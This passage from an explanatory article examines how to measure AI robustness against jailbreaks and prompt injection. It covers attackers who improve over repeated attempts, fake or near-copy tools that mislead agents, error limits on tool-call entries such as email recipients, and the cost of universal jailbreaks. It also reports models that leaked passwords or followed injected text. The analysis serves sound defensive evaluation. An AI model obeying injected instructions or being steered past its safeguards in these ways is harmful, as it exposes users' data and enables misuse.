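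Fifteen independent attempts at the first-round rate would succeed only 4.7 percent of the time, which suggests that the attackers learned. But the first-round rate is based on three successes, so this is weak evidence. A direct comparison on three of the tasks gives stronger evidence. With a limit of 15 attempts for both groups, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36.

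The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a larger follow-up, Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged reviewers' scores for a paper, the attack succeeded against Gemini 26 times out of 60 and never against Opus. An attacker who can choose the task can pick the one where the defender fails most often, so the average understates the risk.

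Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat summarises the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Eight independent attempts, each with a 17.8 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 79 percent of the time, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If those were independent random trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5 percent.

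### A certificate for an agent's choice of tool

When attempts build on one another, a tester can treat the whole attack as a single trial. *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) does this for agents that choose from a public collection of tools. For each request, a search program picks ten of 300 tools, and the agent reads their names and descriptions and chooses one.

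The attacker can publish a few tools of its own. Each time the agent chooses a tool, the attacker rewrites its own tools, for example by copying the parameters of the chosen tool or adding "official" to a name. A trial lasts up to ten rounds, and the agent passes only if it chooses a suitable tool in every round. The rounds depend on one another, but separate trials use separately sampled requests, so a standard confidence interval can be computed across trials. If an agent passes 90 of 100 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its pass rate starts at 82 percent, and this lower bound is the certified accuracy.

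With ten rounds of adaptation, the certified accuracy of four small open models fell close to zero under the two strongest attacks. One made fake tools look attractive, and the other filled the list of ten with near-copies that pushed out the genuine tool. A single round brought certified accuracy below 20 percent for attacks on the search and on the agent's choice. Fixing the search alone would not solve the problem, because accuracy under attack rose only from 28 to 44 percent when the researchers forced the right tool onto the list. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks*, the ICLR 2026 version, reports the same drop to near zero.

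Yeon and colleagues' result is an average over the attacks that a particular attacking model writes, although they describe it as a guarantee on worst-case performance. The near-zero results are still convincing, because a program carried out those attacks. A high certified accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because a better attacker might succeed where this one failed.

### An error limit for each part of a tool call

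Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, limit how often hostile text changes a particular kind of entry in a tool call. Outside text may legitimately shape the body of an email, but it should not choose the recipient. A detector scores each entry by how much more it resembles the outside text than the user's request, and the system allows entries that score below a threshold. To set the threshold for recipients, the method takes n past recipients that people or a program have labelled, and picks the highest threshold at which

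(harmful entries allowed + 1) / (n + 1)

stays within the chosen limit. With 299 past recipients and a limit of 1 percent, the threshold may let through two harmful ones. With 50, no threshold qualifies, because 1/51 is already about 2 percent.

This formula limits the expected error rate. The method needs about 300 examples, with no harmful entry allowed, to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, as in the calculation for random trials. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 examples of passwords and other credentials across six models, which is enough to show a limit of about 3 percent.

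Separate limits matter because the error rate can be low overall but high on the dangerous entries. Recipients, payment accounts and similar targets made up about 12 percent of all entries in the tests, so a 1 percent limit on all entries together would permit an error rate of about 8 percent on those targets if all the errors fell on them.

The guarantee assumes future entries come from the same distribution as past ones. If the distribution changes, the limit can rise by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0.2 can raise a limit of 1 percent to 21 percent, and the attacker influences that distance by choosing new attacks. Recalibrating on labelled examples of a new attack restores the guarantee, but the operator can collect those examples only once the attack exists.

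In the tests, the method did better than this bound suggests. With its thresholds unchanged, it stayed within a 2 percent limit in all eight transfers to new models or attacks. The tests did not include attacks that use a model's weights to optimise the text, as GCG does. When the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent read, the method needed recalibration, and with its standard detector it then blocked or altered 77 percent of harmless entries. Even on the original attacks, rejecting every flagged call cut the estimated share of tasks completed from 35 to 10 percent.

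The denominator in the main guarantee also includes harmless entries. If attackers target only 1 percent of entries, a system that stops no attacks still meets a 1 percent limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version whose denominator includes only attacked entries, and a buyer should ask for that one.

### Hours and dollars as the bound

Another option is to bound the attacker's effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found one in every system it had tested. But it also reports that the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly describes a rise from minutes to several hours over several generations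 of models.

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies credited the progress in safeguards to dedicated engineering, since a model's general capability is only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks.

A fortyfold increase from ten minutes is still less than seven hours. A guarantee would have to show that no attacker can succeed in less than a given time, but these figures show only how long one team took, and another team might be faster. Automation can also replace expert hours with computing. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

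Attacks by people and by programs can be compared by how much money they cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what an attacker must spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast about the ranking from The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tried about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks. Hundreds worked against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, either each or combined, at under $300 per jailbreak found. None worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attacks were not adaptive, so the cost of breaking those two models remains unknown.

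A different collection of attacks gave a different result for Fable 5. 0DIN, a security programme that catalogues jailbreaks, found that 11 known jailbreaks worked on the model on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The two tests may define success differently, but whether a model withstands 1,500 attacks depends on which attacks are used as much as on the model.

Developers' figures often omit how much effort an attack takes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If instead the same few prompts always work and the rest always fail, an attacker who knows a working prompt needs only one attempt, and repeating the others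 doesn't help. The refusal rate alone does not distinguish these cases, and it leaves out the separate classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model.

### What enforces a limit on attempts

A company that runs its own chatbot can count attempts by account, investigate suspicious activity and ban users. OpenAI's safeguards include detecting misuse after the fact, acting against those responsible, and using context from a user's other conversations. OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

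A defender does better when it remembers earlier attempts. On three tasks in *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers succeeded in 57 percent of contests against a defender that started afresh each round and in 31 percent against one that remembered earlier rounds. An attacker can get around that memory by opening a new account. If a service bans each account after ten attempts, an attacker with 100 accounts still gets 1,000 attempts, and the 63 percent figure applies again. At $20 per account, this costs $2,000, which would deter someone hoping to steal $500 but probably not someone who wants to build a weapon.

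Account limits work less well against prompt injection, because the attacker needs no account with the service. Someone who sends a hostile email to 1,000 people makes 1,000 attempts, but each recipient's agent receives only one. The operator has to compare messages across users to notice the pattern.

Attackers can also practise elsewhere and share what they find. When Jain and colleagues replayed input sequences that had succeeded once, the sequences worked again on the same model 67 percent of the time and on a different model 12 percent of the time, but those found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72 percent of the time. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, resending a successful prompt produced another harmful answer about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, someone who copies such a prompt and sends it ten times has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, even if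 its discoverer needed thousands of attempts.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which prevents old ones from returning unnoticed.

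None of these limits applies to an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers. The developer has no account to ban and no log to inspect, and only the cost of computing limits the number of attempts. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that developers cannot patch copies they have already released, so one shared jailbreak can keep working on them indefinitely.
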